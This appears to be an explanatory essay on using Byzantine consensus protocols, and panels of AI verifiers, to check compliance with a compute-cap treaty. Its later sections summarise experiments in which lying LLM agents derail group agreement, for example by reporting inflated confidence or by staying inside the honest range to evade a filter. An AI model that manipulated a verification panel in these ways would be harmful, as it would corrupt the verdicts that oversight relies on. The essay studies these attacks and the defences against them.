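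The same paper looks for cases where they might be useful by measuring depth, its term for how far an honest participant can rely on others.

- Every honest participant has at least depth 0.
- A participant has depth 1 if all members of at least one of its quorums are honest.
- It has depth 2 if all members of at least one of its quorums have depth 1 or more, and so on.

At depth 0, a protocol can guarantee nothing. At depth 1, it can guarantee consistent broadcast, in which no two such participants accept different messages from the same sender, although some may accept none if the sender is dishonest. Reliable broadcast also guarantees that if one of them accepts a message, they all eventually do. Reliable broadcast and consensus both require at least depth 2. The best protocols known so far require depth 3 for reliable broadcast and depth 10 for consensus.

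*Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar and colleagues, July 2026) proves that private lists never make reliable broadcast or consensus possible where a common list could not. Private lists do tolerate more combinations of liars, but in all the additional cases no honest participant has a depth greater than 1.

For example, three states might trust one another in a ring, where A trusts itself and B, B trusts itself and C, and C trusts itself and A. Each state's only quorum is itself and the state it trusts.

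These lists satisfy B3. A suspects only C and B suspects only A, so their lists together leave out B and have no suspect in common. The same is true of the other pairs. Three states therefore seem able to tolerate one liar without signatures, which is impossible when they all share one list.

If C lies, A still has an honest quorum, A and B, so it has depth 1. B's only quorum includes C, so B has depth 0. Neither reaches the depth that consensus requires, because A relies on B and B relies on C. The same happens, with the roles changed, if A or B lies.

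The proof converts private lists into a common one by replacing each member of a private quorum with one of that member's own quorums and merging the results. A certificate under the new system thus requires agreement from the participants A trusts and from those they trust in turn. In the ring, A's quorum is A and B. Replacing A with A and B, and B with B and C, gives all three states. The other two quorums give the same result, so the common system has a single quorum of all three and tolerates no liars. The conversion loses nothing that matters, because the ring could not support consensus with a liar even before it.

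In a larger example, Amores-Sesar and colleagues give one of five participants a quorum of only itself and one other. That participant has depth 1 even if the other three lie, a case that the common list cannot include. But its honest partner has no honest quorum of its own, so consensus is impossible. Only two of the five participants can fail alone and still leave somebody with depth 2. A common rule that requires four votes out of five works if any one participant fails.

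States that disclose their lists would therefore do better to merge them for reliable broadcast and consensus. The common system also protects honest states that misjudged the liars, as long as the liars would have left at least one participant with depth 2. Merging requires little computation, because a participant can tell whether the votes it has received include a common quorum with at most 2n checks against the private lists, or ten for five states.

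Converting the lists also spares designers from rebuilding their protocols. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if private quorums simply replace ordinary ones in a standard procedure for collecting participants' inputs, the participants may no longer end up with a large enough set of inputs in common.

The theorem in *Symmetry all the way down* applies only to unsigned protocols with no limit on message delays, so it does not settle what private lists could achieve for states that sign their messages and can rely on a deadline. For protocols with a known limit on delays, Damgård and colleagues found that private lists were strictly more powerful than a common list for some tasks. The theorem also measures trust only by depth, and Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether another measure would reveal further possibilities.

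A more practical limitation is that the participants can build the common system only if they know one another's lists. A dishonest state could submit a false list, send different lists to different partners, or even choose a list that makes B3 fail. If the lists remain secret, nobody can check beforehand that they are compatible, and building a common system without that check is an open problem. Governments would therefore have to tell their rivals which states they expect to lie together, possibly including their own allies.

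## Does agreement make the verdict true?

Consensus gives four verifiers one answer about A's training run, but that answer can still be wrong. Suppose all four estimate the number of operations from one electricity meter in A's data centre, and the meter reads a third below the true consumption. They will agree on a false count, however well the protocol works. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate devices for any important input. A missile defence system, for example, needs redundant radars as well as redundant computers.

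A treaty needs several independent sources of evidence and a protocol that gives every verifier the same readings from them. Adding meters does not remove the need for the protocol, because a faulty meter can show different values to different verifiers.

The protocol handles only what the verifiers report, so it can guarantee at most that the verdict bears some stated relation to the honest reports. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", but did not try to define the term. Later researchers have proposed several validity conditions that partly define it.

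### What validity conditions promise

Suppose the treaty has four grades of verdict: compliant, minor breach, moderate breach and serious breach. A's verifier lies, B and C honestly find a minor breach, and D honestly finds a serious one.

| Validity condition | What it requires | Verdicts it allows here |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If all honest verifiers find the same grade, that is the verdict | all four grades |
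| Honest range | The verdict lies between the lowest and highest honest findings | minor, moderate, serious |
| Strong validity | The verdict is some honest verifier's finding | minor, serious |
| Intrusion tolerance, added to unanimity | The verdict is some honest verifier's finding, or "no verdict" | minor, serious, "no verdict" |
| External validity | The verdict passes a check that everybody can run | any grade that passes |

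(The names vary. *On the Validity of Consensus* uses "strong validity" for what the table calls unanimity.)

Unanimity, the usual condition, guarantees almost nothing about measurements, because it applies only when all honest participants start with the same value. Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of a group that must agree on the temperature of a room. Honest members' thermometers differ slightly, so the condition does not apply, and the group may settle on a temperature that a dishonest member made up. Operation counts have the same problem.

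Some protocols can return a verdict that nobody proposed. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a way to agree on a longer value by running a yes-or-no protocol once for each of its bits. Two bits can encode the four grades as compliant (00), minor breach (01), moderate breach (10) and serious breach (11). If B and C find a minor breach and D a moderate one, they disagree on both bits, so each bit can come out as 0 or 1. The protocol may then output 11, a serious breach, or 00, no breach.

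Strong validity rules this out. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) calls it the most reliable kind of consensus, on the grounds that false values from faulty participants cannot influence the outcome. That seems too generous, because a faulty participant can still influence the choice between two honest findings, and an honest finding can be mistaken.

It also takes more participants. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) showed that the number needed grows with the number of possible verdicts. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition as *n* > *mf* for *m* possible verdicts and credits it to Fitzi and Garay.

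Suppose three verifiers choose among three verdicts and one may lie. Each votes for a different verdict and otherwise follows the protocol. Whichever verdict wins, its only supporter may be the liar. With *m* verdicts and up to *f* liars, the same problem can arise in any group of up to *mf* members, because the votes can split so that no verdict receives more than *f*. With *mf*+1 members, at least one verdict must receive *f*+1 votes, and at least one of those votes is honest. Verifiers that hold the same list of votes can therefore satisfy strong validity by choosing the most common verdict.

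### A test for any condition

*On the Validity of Consensus* gives a general test for whether verifiers can satisfy a validity condition when messages may be late. It treats the condition as a list of the admissible verdicts for each possible combination of honest inputs. Verifiers can wait for only *n*−*f* votes, so each possible set of *n*−*f* votes must have a verdict that is admissible in every situation that could have produced it. Those situations include ones in which up to *f* of the votes are false and the missing votes are honest but slow. If *n* is greater than 3*f* and a computer can always find such a verdict, the verifiers can agree on one set of *n*−*f* votes and output the corresponding verdict.

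Under strong validity, a verdict is safe only if at least *f*+1 of the *n*−*f* votes support it. Some verdict is certain to get that many votes only if *n*−*f* > *mf*, or *n* > (*m*+1)*f*. The table gives the minimum *n* for one liar.

| Possible verdicts | Signed messages, on time | Unsigned messages, on time | Messages may be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

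If messages may be late and one verifier may lie, negotiators who add "inconclusive" to a yes-or-no verdict need five verifiers instead of four. With four possible verdicts and two liars, they need eleven.

For *n* ≤ 3*f*, the paper proves that verifiers can satisfy a condition only if some verdict is always admissible, in which case they could output that verdict without exchanging any messages. A presumption of innocence can be such a condition. If the treaty requires only that an honest verifier support any finding of violation, three verifiers can comply by always acquitting.

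### Cheaper promises and stronger ones

A treaty body can keep four grades without requiring strong validity. One way is to allow "no verdict" whenever the honest verifiers are not unanimous, though disagreement may be common. Another is to replace the votes on bits with a series of yes-or-no questions. The verifiers decide whether the breach was at least minor, then whether it was at least moderate, then whether it was serious, and stop at the first "no". Each answer has the support of at least one honest verifier, so the result always lies within the range of the honest verifiers' grades, and ordinary yes-or-no consensus is enough. In the example with the bits, the verdict could only be minor or moderate.

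This works because the grades form a scale. Constantinescu and colleagues warn that a range has no meaning in a vote between candidates, even if somebody numbers them. Suppose verifiers must decide whether a secret data centre belongs to state 1, 2 or 3. If the honest verifiers are split between 1 and 3, blaming state 2 would still fall within the honest range.

Governments might reasonably expect a protocol to go further and return the verdict that most honest verifiers support. No protocol can guarantee this if messages may be late. Suppose B and C vote "violation", D votes "compliant", and A's vote has not arrived. If A is the faulty verifier, most honest verifiers support "violation". But if B is lying and A is honest and about to vote "compliant", most honest verifiers support "compliant". No verdict is right in both cases.

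Fitzi and Garay studied a weaker version in *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003). Their differential condition allows another value to have more honest supporters than the winning one, by at most a fixed margin. Cachin and colleagues report that this margin cannot be smaller than 2*f* in an asynchronous network. Up to *f* honest votes for the leading verdict can be late while *f* liars vote for the other, which cancels a lead of 2*f*.

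In a group of four verifiers with one liar, the verdict is safe only if all three honest verifiers agree. With ten verifiers and one liar, a six-to-three split among the nine honest verifiers is safe, but a five-to-four split is not. Extra verifiers beyond 3*f*+1 are therefore useful even if the expected number of liars stays the same.

### Checks that everyone can run

Under external validity, every verifier applies the same test to a proposed verdict, whoever proposed it, and rejects the verdict if it fails. For a training run, the test could require a file that names the run, carries the right signatures and shows the arithmetic. If the logs list 8,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), the total must be 8 × 10^25 operations.

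A liar's proposal can pass such a test. If A left another 4,000 chips out of the logs, the true total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the arithmetic in the file is still correct. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) notes that external validity does not ensure that the decision comes from an honest participant. It describes an improved protocol by Abraham, Malkhi and Spiegelman that chooses an honest participant's value with a probability of at least one half. For a treaty, extending the test would be more useful, for example by requiring the chip logs to match independent electricity readings.

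External validity also requires a test that gives every honest verifier the same answer, as He and Yu stress. Such a test is easy to devise for sums and signatures, but harder for a question such as whether A split one run into two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each to stay under the cap.

### When nobody has cheated

The verdict can depend on chance even when all four verifiers are honest. Suppose A abandoned a first attempt at a run after 2 × 10^25 operations, then completed a second using 9 × 10^25. A and D count only the completed attempt and vote "compliant". B and C read the treaty as covering both and vote "violation". If the protocol takes the majority of the first three votes to arrive, the verdict is "violation" when A's or D's vote arrives last, and "compliant" when B's or C's does.

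Unanimity and strong validity both permit either result, and an audit of the messages would find no fault with anyone. The losing side may still suspect manipulation. The same thing can happen when everyone interprets the rule the same way but B's inspectors have visited a building that D's have not.

The verifiers can avoid many such splits by agreeing on the evidence before working out the verdict. In He and Yu's model, each request for a judgment has an identifier that ties it to one package of evidence and one version of the policy. A participant that follows the protocol rejects the request or abstains if the identifiers do not match, so nobody can combine judgments about different evidence into one certificate. If the policy specifies whether abandoned attempts count, A, B, C and D must all get the same total from the same package.

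The package creates a political problem, since a state that suspects a hidden run because of a spy or a satellite image may not want to reveal its source. If it withholds the evidence, the common verdict will be reached without what may be the best information available. Where the rule requires judgment, honest verifiers can still disagree. They can also all make the same mistake, especially if they rely on similar AI models.

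### Mean and median

When verifiers disagree about a quantity, they can combine their estimates instead of voting. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, and A, B and C honestly estimate A's run at 8.1, 8.4 and 8.9 × 10^25. D wants A penalised and reports 3 × 10^26.

- The mean is (8.1 + 8.4 + 8.9 + 30) / 4 = 13.85, well above the cap.
- The median of four numbers is halfway between the two in the middle, here 8.4 and 8.9. That makes 8.65, below the cap.

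D can push the mean as high as it likes by reporting a larger number, but it cannot raise the median any further. If D reported zero instead, the median would be 8.25. With one liar among four, at most one report can fall outside the range of the honest ones, so the two middle numbers are always within it. In general, the verifiers can discard the *f* highest and *f* lowest of at least 2*f*+1 reports, and everything left is in the honest range.

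The median protects a compliant state from a false accusation and stops a guilty state from hiding a violation by reporting a low figure. If B, C and D honestly estimate 11, 11.5 and 12 and A reports 1, the mean is below 9 but the median is 11.25.

When the honest estimates are close to the cap, however, one liar can still determine the verdict. Suppose the honest estimates are 9.4, 9.8 and 10.3. If D reports 30, the median is 10.05, a violation, but if D reports zero, the median is 9.6, which is compliant. The verifiers must also broadcast their estimates through a Byzantine protocol before anyone calculates a median, so that D cannot send 30 to B and zero to C.

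Lamport and colleagues found that if the relays in their unsigned protocol take medians instead of majorities, the result stays within the range of values that the input device supplied. That would help when a run is still in progress and an honest meter shows each verifier a slightly different count.

### Estimates with a margin of error

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a verifier is. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) assumes that every sensor reports a range, and counts a sensor as correct only if its range contains the true value and is not too wide. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n*−*f* of the ranges. Marzullo's method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least *n*−*f* ranges, and reports everything between them.

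To find the limits, a verifier sorts the endpoints of all the ranges and goes through them from lowest to highest, adding one to a count where a range begins and subtracting one where a range ends. The lower limit is the first value at which the count reaches *n*−*f*. The same procedure from highest to lowest gives the upper limit.

Suppose A reports 8.0–8.8, B reports 8.2–10.6 and C reports 8.4–10.2, in units of 10^25. At most one of the four verifiers is faulty, so the true value lies in at least three of their ranges.

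| D's range | Values in at least three ranges | Combined range |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3–11.3 | 8.4–8.8 | 8.4–8.8 |
| 10.1–11.1 | 8.4–8.8 and 10.1–10.2 | 8.4–10.2 |

In the first row, the combined range is narrower than any of the four reported ranges and entirely below the cap. D's range lies entirely outside it, so D must be faulty. In the second row, A and D contradict each other, and either may be wrong. The method has to cover both possibilities, and it includes the gap between them only so that the result is a single range.

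A shift of 0.2 in D's report thus turns a clear result into an open one. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) explains that such jumps can jolt a machine that acts on the readings. Rushby generally prefers a method by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the reports produce only small changes in the result. This method takes the (*f*+1)th highest of the lower ends and the (*f*+1)th lowest of the upper ends. Here that gives 8.4–10.2 in both rows, so the result no longer jumps, but it also fails to clear A in the first row. A treaty body that operates no machinery may prefer Marzullo's narrower range.

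Here too, tolerating one faulty sensor takes at least four sensors, though not because of equivocation. Marzullo proves that if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the combined range is no wider than that of some correct sensor. With one faulty sensor among three, the combined range can be wider than either correct range. If half or more are faulty, the faulty sensors can make it arbitrarily wide.

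A range may straddle the cap, so the treaty's drafters have to decide how to apply the cap when that happens. Marzullo discusses a valve that must open when the pressure in a vessel exceeds a maximum. To avoid an explosion, the valve should open if any part of the range is above the maximum, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. The drafters could likewise require an inspection if any part of the range is above the cap, since inspections are fairly harmless, and impose penalties only if the whole range is above it. This creates a third outcome without requiring a fifth verifier, because the verifiers only have to agree on the ranges and can calculate the outcome from them.

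The method also depends on sensors that fail independently, so four estimates from one set of chip logs would count as a single sensor. The sensors can measure different things. Marzullo mentions that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer using Boyle's law, and verifiers could similarly estimate operations from electricity use, chip logs and the heat that the cooling system removes.

Rushby used a proof checker to confirm that Marzullo's range always contains the true value, provided that no more than *f* of the reported ranges miss it. Honest mistakes count toward that limit as well as lies. Suppose the true count in the first row of the table is 10.5, A's range of 8.0–8.8 is a lie, and C's range of 8.4–10.2 is an honest estimate that is slightly low. Two ranges miss the true value, although only one verifier has lied. The method then puts the run at 8.4–8.8, clears A, and identifies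 D as faulty even though D's range was correct.

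## What changes when the verifiers are AI systems?

Engineers designed Byzantine protocols for replicas, machines that run the same program on the same input. If two replicas return different results, at least one is faulty. If f+1 replicas return the same result, that result is correct, because at least one of them is honest and honest replicas compute correctly.

Neither rule holds for AI systems that judge evidence. Suppose B and C each use a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to decide whether A split one training run in two to stay under the cap. Both models receive the same file and follow the protocol, but B's model finds one run and C's finds two. Even two copies of one model can differ, since language models normally choose their words partly at random. And even if both models find two runs, both may be wrong.

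In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu sort such epistemic faults by their effect. Coherent faults, in which several honest verifiers endorse the same false finding, can produce a false verdict. Dispersive faults, in which the verifiers give different answers, abstain or run out of time, can leave the group without a verdict.

### What votes cannot prove

He and Yu prove that a rule cannot guarantee a correct verdict if it depends only on who voted and how they voted. Suppose a treaty body accepts the finding "A complied" whenever enough signed votes support it, and the verifiers receive identical files and cast identical votes in two cases. In the first, the logs are complete and A complied. In the second, A left a third of its chips out of the logs and broke the cap. Because the rule depends only on the votes, the body accepts the finding in both cases. Requiring more votes, or even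 unanimity, makes no difference if nothing limits how many honest verifiers can err together.

A guarantee therefore needs more than votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a fixed test that settles the question, a verifier that everyone trusts, independent evidence that rules out the false reading, and a measured limit on how many honest verifiers endorse the same error.

Another of their theorems applies to a treaty body that runs enough copies of one model to form a quorum. If a hidden flaw makes all the copies endorse the same false finding in 2% of cases, the body will reach a false verdict in at least 2% of cases, however many more copies it adds.

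### Seven verifiers with room for mistakes

He and Yu's own thresholds rely on measured limits. Besides f, the number of liars, they use two budgets that count only honest verifiers:

- *e* limits how many endorse the same false finding.
- *u* limits how many fail to cast a usable vote for a true finding, because they reject it, abstain, answer late or describe it in an incompatible form.

Each budget has a stated risk of being too low, for example 5%. A quorum of *q* out of *n* verifiers must then meet three conditions.

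1. Correctness: *q* > *f* + *e*. Otherwise the liars and the mistaken verifiers could certify a false finding together.
2. Agreement: 2*q* − *n* > *f*. This is the usual condition for two quorums to share an honest member. The budget *e* does not appear in it, because a mistaken honest verifier still signs only one finding.
3. Progress: *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*. Enough usable votes must remain if all the liars stay silent.

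A quorum size can meet all three only if *n* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* and *n* > 3*f* + 2*u*. With no honest mistakes, *e* and *u* are zero and these conditions reduce to the familiar *n* > 3*f*.

He and Yu work through two groups of seven verifiers with one liar each, using figures they invented for illustration.

| Group | *e* | *u* | Smallest *q* for correctness | Smallest *q* for agreement | Largest *q* for progress | Workable quorum |
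|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | none |
| Models from three families | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the mixed group, the liar and two mistaken verifiers can give a false finding only three signatures, two short of a quorum. If the liar is silent and an honest verifier abstains, five votes remain, which is exactly a quorum.

Designers could instead treat the two mistaken verifiers as liars, but the group would then need ten verifiers to tolerate three liars. With separate limits for liars and mistaken verifiers, even six would be enough if *e* and *u* stayed the same.

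A group of four verifiers has less room for error. To guard against one liar, it needs a quorum of three, so it can tolerate a false endorsement from one honest verifier but not an abstention. If the liar stays silent and an honest verifier abstains, only two votes remain and the group can't reach a verdict.

Measuring *e* and *u* is difficult. He and Yu propose testing the verifiers on cases with known answers, repeating the tests about every 30 days and after any change of model, and falling back on a stricter threshold or human review when the results expire. They note that a few hundred test cases cannot support a claim of one error in a million. Their budgets can also fail if an adversary chooses the cases after seeing the test results. A state under inspection is in that position, because it can study the verifiers' models before deciding how to arrange its training run. Average error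 rates would then be a poor guide to the verifiers' accuracy on that run.

### How many separate opinions?

Measurements on panels of AI judges suggest that the judges often make the same errors. Researchers can estimate how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to by dividing *n*, the number of judges, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

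*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

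Using different families therefore helps, but only up to a point. If every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.34, even an enormous panel would be worth fewer than three independent votes. The same figures may not apply to evidence about training runs, so a treaty body would have to make its own measurements.

He and Yu point out that correlations between pairs are also not enough to set *e*. Suppose three verifiers are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. These figures are possible if the number of wrong verifiers is always one or three, with all three failing together in a quarter of cases. They are also possible if the number is always zero or two, so that all three never fail together. The treaty body would therefore have to measure directly how often a whole quorum errs.

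Panels of varied models can still do much better than a single model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype tested on 500 proposed changes to computer infrastructure. The prototype combined models from different families, gave them different roles such as security auditor or database administrator, and let some roles veto a change. It cut the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% for a single model to 0.3%. That result excludes ambiguous scenarios, and the hardest treaty cases would probably be ambiguous.

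### One stale source, three votes

Different models can fail together if they read the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures this danger by the "structural cut", the smallest number of underlying faults that can affect enough reviewers to determine a decision.

In their example, three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of the five read the same outdated data source. That one fault affects enough reviewers to decide the outcome, so the cut is 1. For a treaty, the source could be a server that still holds last month's chip logs.

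Adding reviewers does not help if the threshold stays at three. The original three can still carry the decision with the same bad data, even in a group of nine or ninety. The group has to change the threshold or the sources:

- If four of the five must approve, the stale server is not enough, and one more reviewer must fail for another reason. The cut is then 2.
- If four reviewers with separate sources join and five of the nine must approve, the cut rises to 3.
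- If each of the original five reads a separate source, the cut is also 3.

Raising the threshold makes it easier for silent members to block a verdict, so separate sources are the better remedy where they exist.

The count also depends on how far back the investigators trace the data. Two reviewers may use different services that both draw on one database. He and Yu prove that discovering more shared sources can lower the cut but never raise it. If all five treaty verifiers rely on logs from A's own data centre, the cut is 1, and the single source belongs to the state under inspection.

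A cut of 3 means that a false approval takes at least three faults, provided that every wrong approval stems from a listed fault and the map of which reviewers each fault can reach is complete. An unlisted bias that all the models picked up in training would break this guarantee.

These results on the cut are theorems. He and Yu also ran simulations in which three reviewers decided by majority after a fault corrupted some of the evidence. With one shared source, the group approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of trials when the reviewers had the same model label and 96.8% when they had three different labels. With separate sources, it did so in 6.7%. But the reviewers were simple programs that passed on a fault with a preset probability, so the simulation shows only that the software behaves as the theory predicts. He and Yu have also written 120 test tasks for real models, 80 of them unsafe,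 but report no results from them.

### Can AI agents reach agreement by talking?

Everything so far assumes that the verifiers follow a fixed protocol for exchanging and counting votes. A group of language models could also try to agree through discussion. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), using Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B.

Agents in groups of 4, 8 or 16 each started with a random number between 0 and 50, and each group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of its starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another.

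Even without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller. Valid agreement fell from 46.6% of runs in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Telling the larger model that liars might be present reduced its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents that used the larger model. The liars could not equivocate, because each had to send everybody the same message, but they still made agreement rarer. In most failures, the agents kept talking without agreeing, rather than agreeing on a wrong number.

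If no agent lies, a fixed protocol can easily solve the task by having every agent adopt the lowest number from the first round.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found a similar gap with Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They combined 15 honest agents with varying numbers of liars. With six liars among 21 agents, which satisfies *n* ≥ 3*f*+1, none of 30 runs reached agreement, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The theorem guarantees that a suitable protocol exists, but agents may not find one by talking.

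Anand and Pappas then had ordinary software filter the numbers before each agent saw them, discarding as many of the highest and as many of the lowest as there were liars. Agreement rose to almost 100%. The filter also worked when they overestimated the number of liars, discarding six numbers at each end when there were four, two or no liars. But the liars in this experiment did not know about the filter, and they pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a liar who stays within the honest range could evade it.

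### Why another study found AI agents more reliable

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. They found language-model agents more sceptical of false messages than "traditional" agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. Groups of seven traditional agents failed once more than two or three were malicious. Groups of seven language models still answered 70–90% of mathematics questions correctly with six malicious members, far more than the classical limit of two. On questions about safe and unsafe requests, they answered 10–90% correctly, depending on how the agents were connected.

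The malicious agents, however, were not liars in the Byzantine sense. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older, weaker model than the honest agents' GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task on which the weaker model was more likely to fail, but it often answered correctly. Before any discussion of the mathematics questions, 63–71% of all the agents' answers were correct. If all six malicious agents had answered wrongly, at most one in seven answers (14%) could have been correct. The experiment therefore shows that language models can correct one another's errors, not that they can overcome six deliberate liars.

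The two sets of findings also concern different abilities. An agent can check a false message about a mathematics question by solving the problem itself, but when agents must agree on an arbitrary number, there is no right answer to check against and they can succeed only by coordinating. For treaty verifiers, this suggests having models examine the evidence and a conventional protocol collect their findings.

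Newer models may coordinate better, since the larger Qwen3 model reached valid agreement about four times as often as the smaller one. But the most recent models in these experiments, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-sol, took part only in tests with right answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used those tests to compare defences against liars.

### Weighing opinions instead of counting them

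One such defence gives confident answers more weight. In Zheng and colleagues' method, an agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. In one of their examples, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.656 beats six wrong answers with a confidence of 0.005 each.

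The same rule, which selects the answer with the highest average confidence, lets a single liar win. If six honest agents report a confidence of 0.95 and a liar reports 1.0 for a false answer, the group selects the false answer. Lee and colleagues tested this attack with three liars and four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol. The honest agents had answered every question in a mathematics competition correctly on their own, but their accuracy fell to 10% when the group used confidence weighting.

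Zheng and colleagues also have a version that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity instead of asking agents how confident they are. In a fully connected group of seven agents, it produced correct answers throughout, even though six started with wrong ones. But to use it, rival states would have to give one another access to the inner workings of their verifiers and prove that the readings came from the model actually in use.

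Lee and colleagues instead let each agent judge the answers it receives. The agent scores every answer with its own model, discards up to a set number of those that score lower than its own answer, and then reconsiders. In the test with GPT-5.6-sol, honest agents maintained 93% accuracy. The method works only if a model can recognise a good answer, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attack, and only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

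*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses a separate group of evaluators. Each evaluator scores every answer on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and logic. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then selects the answer with the best result.

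Jo and Park tested the method with eight honest evaluators, including models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families. It still chose a correct answer when they added six liars. With seven liars, it chose a liar's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The likely reason is that the method uses the geometric median, the point at which equal pulls towards all the sets of scores balance. Seven liars who give identical scores all pull towards the same point. Eight honest evaluators who disagree pull in slightly different directions, so their combined pull can be weaker.

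A median also cannot correct an error that honest evaluators share. In Jo and Park's example with eight honest evaluators and one liar, the winning answer was correct, but a wrong answer came fourth, ahead of two correct ones. Without the top three answers, the system would have chosen that wrong answer.

### Replacing judgment with calculation

A treaty body can avoid many of these problems by asking AI verifiers to make fewer judgments. If the treaty states exactly how to calculate the number of operations, every verifier can run the same calculation on the same file. Honest verifiers then get the same result, as replicas do, and the ordinary bounds apply again.

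He and Yu describe two files that grant the same access rights but list them in a different order. A program that compares only the raw text treats them as different, so honest votes for the same content may not count together. Verifiers must convert all files into a standard form before comparing them. Two programs can also interpret the same rule differently. Using one shared program would prevent this, but a bug in it would cause every verifier to err at once. Even separately written programs can fail together, as they did in older experiments that He and Yu cite.

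As with any fixed test, the logs may be incomplete, and some questions may have no agreed formula. However, rerunning parts of the training would test more than checking the logs alone.

Even then, a model's suspicion can sometimes lead to evidence that anyone can check. Suppose C's model suspects that A's second run continued the first. C identifies the file that the first run produced at its end and the file from which the second run started, and every verifier compares the two with a simple program. If the files match, the others can accept the finding without trusting C's model. If they don't, A may still have altered the file between the runs, so a verdict of "compliant" still depends on how well the models searched.

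## What can two or three rivals still achieve?

Better evidence can make each verifier more accurate, but it does not add participants. Two states still cannot reach consensus if either may lie, and three can tolerate a liar only if they sign their messages and the messages arrive on time. Groups with too few members for consensus have to settle for weaker goals.

| Group | Out of reach | Still possible |
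|---|---|---|
| Two states, either of which may lie | consensus on a verdict | a joint verdict whenever both sign it |
| Three states, one liar, no agreed signing keys | a guaranteed broadcast or verdict | a broadcast that either works or fails for everybody |
| Three states, one liar, signed messages that may be late | consensus on a verdict | no conflicting verdicts, if all three must sign |
| Four states, two liars, signed messages that may be late | consensus on a verdict | proof against both liars, if they cause conflicting verdicts |

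The simplest of these arrangements requires every state's signature. No number of liars can then produce conflicting verdicts, but an accused state can block its own conviction by refusing to sign. If three states want to be able to finish without one member when messages may be late, a single liar can lead the other two to conflicting verdicts. This follows from a general limit stated in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

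### Proof after the fact

A protocol is accountable if a breakdown of agreement leaves evidence of who caused it. Suppose four verifiers use quorums of three, which protects them against one liar, but both A and D lie. A leads the case, and messages between B and C are late. A and D sign "violation" with B and "compliant" with C, which produces two certificates:

- "violation", signed by A, B and D;
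- "compliant", signed by A, C and D.

An honest verifier signs only one verdict under each leader. Anyone who holds both certificates can therefore prove that A and D broke the rules, without trusting B or C. In a group of 3f+1 verifiers, this method identifies at least f+1 liars.

The proof is harder when the certificates come from rounds with different leaders, because an honest verifier may change its vote between rounds. In PBFT, it does so if the new leader presents signed statements from a quorum about what each member had prepared, and nothing in them requires it to keep the earlier verdict. Suppose A leads a round in which B records "violation" with signatures from A, B and D, while C is disconnected. D leads the next round and presents statements from A, C and D that none of them had prepared "violation". C's statement is true, but those from A and D are false, because both had signed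 "commit" messages for that verdict. C accepts the statements and joins A and D in signing a certificate for "compliant".

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the first certificate and the three statements together prove that A and D are guilty. C received the statements, so one honest witness that keeps its messages is enough to prove this.

Whether such evidence exists can depend on details that do not affect a protocol's normal operation. One version of PBFT replaces many signatures with codes that sender and receiver compute from a shared secret. The receiver could have computed such a code itself, so the code is not evidence to anyone else. Sheng and colleagues prove that this version never yields enough evidence to convict anyone. They also compare three versions of the HotStuff protocol, which differ only in what a vote records about the earlier certificate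 it relies on. In a group of four, two of the versions can yield proof against two liars, and the third against at most one. Threshold signatures cause a similar problem because they do not show who signed.

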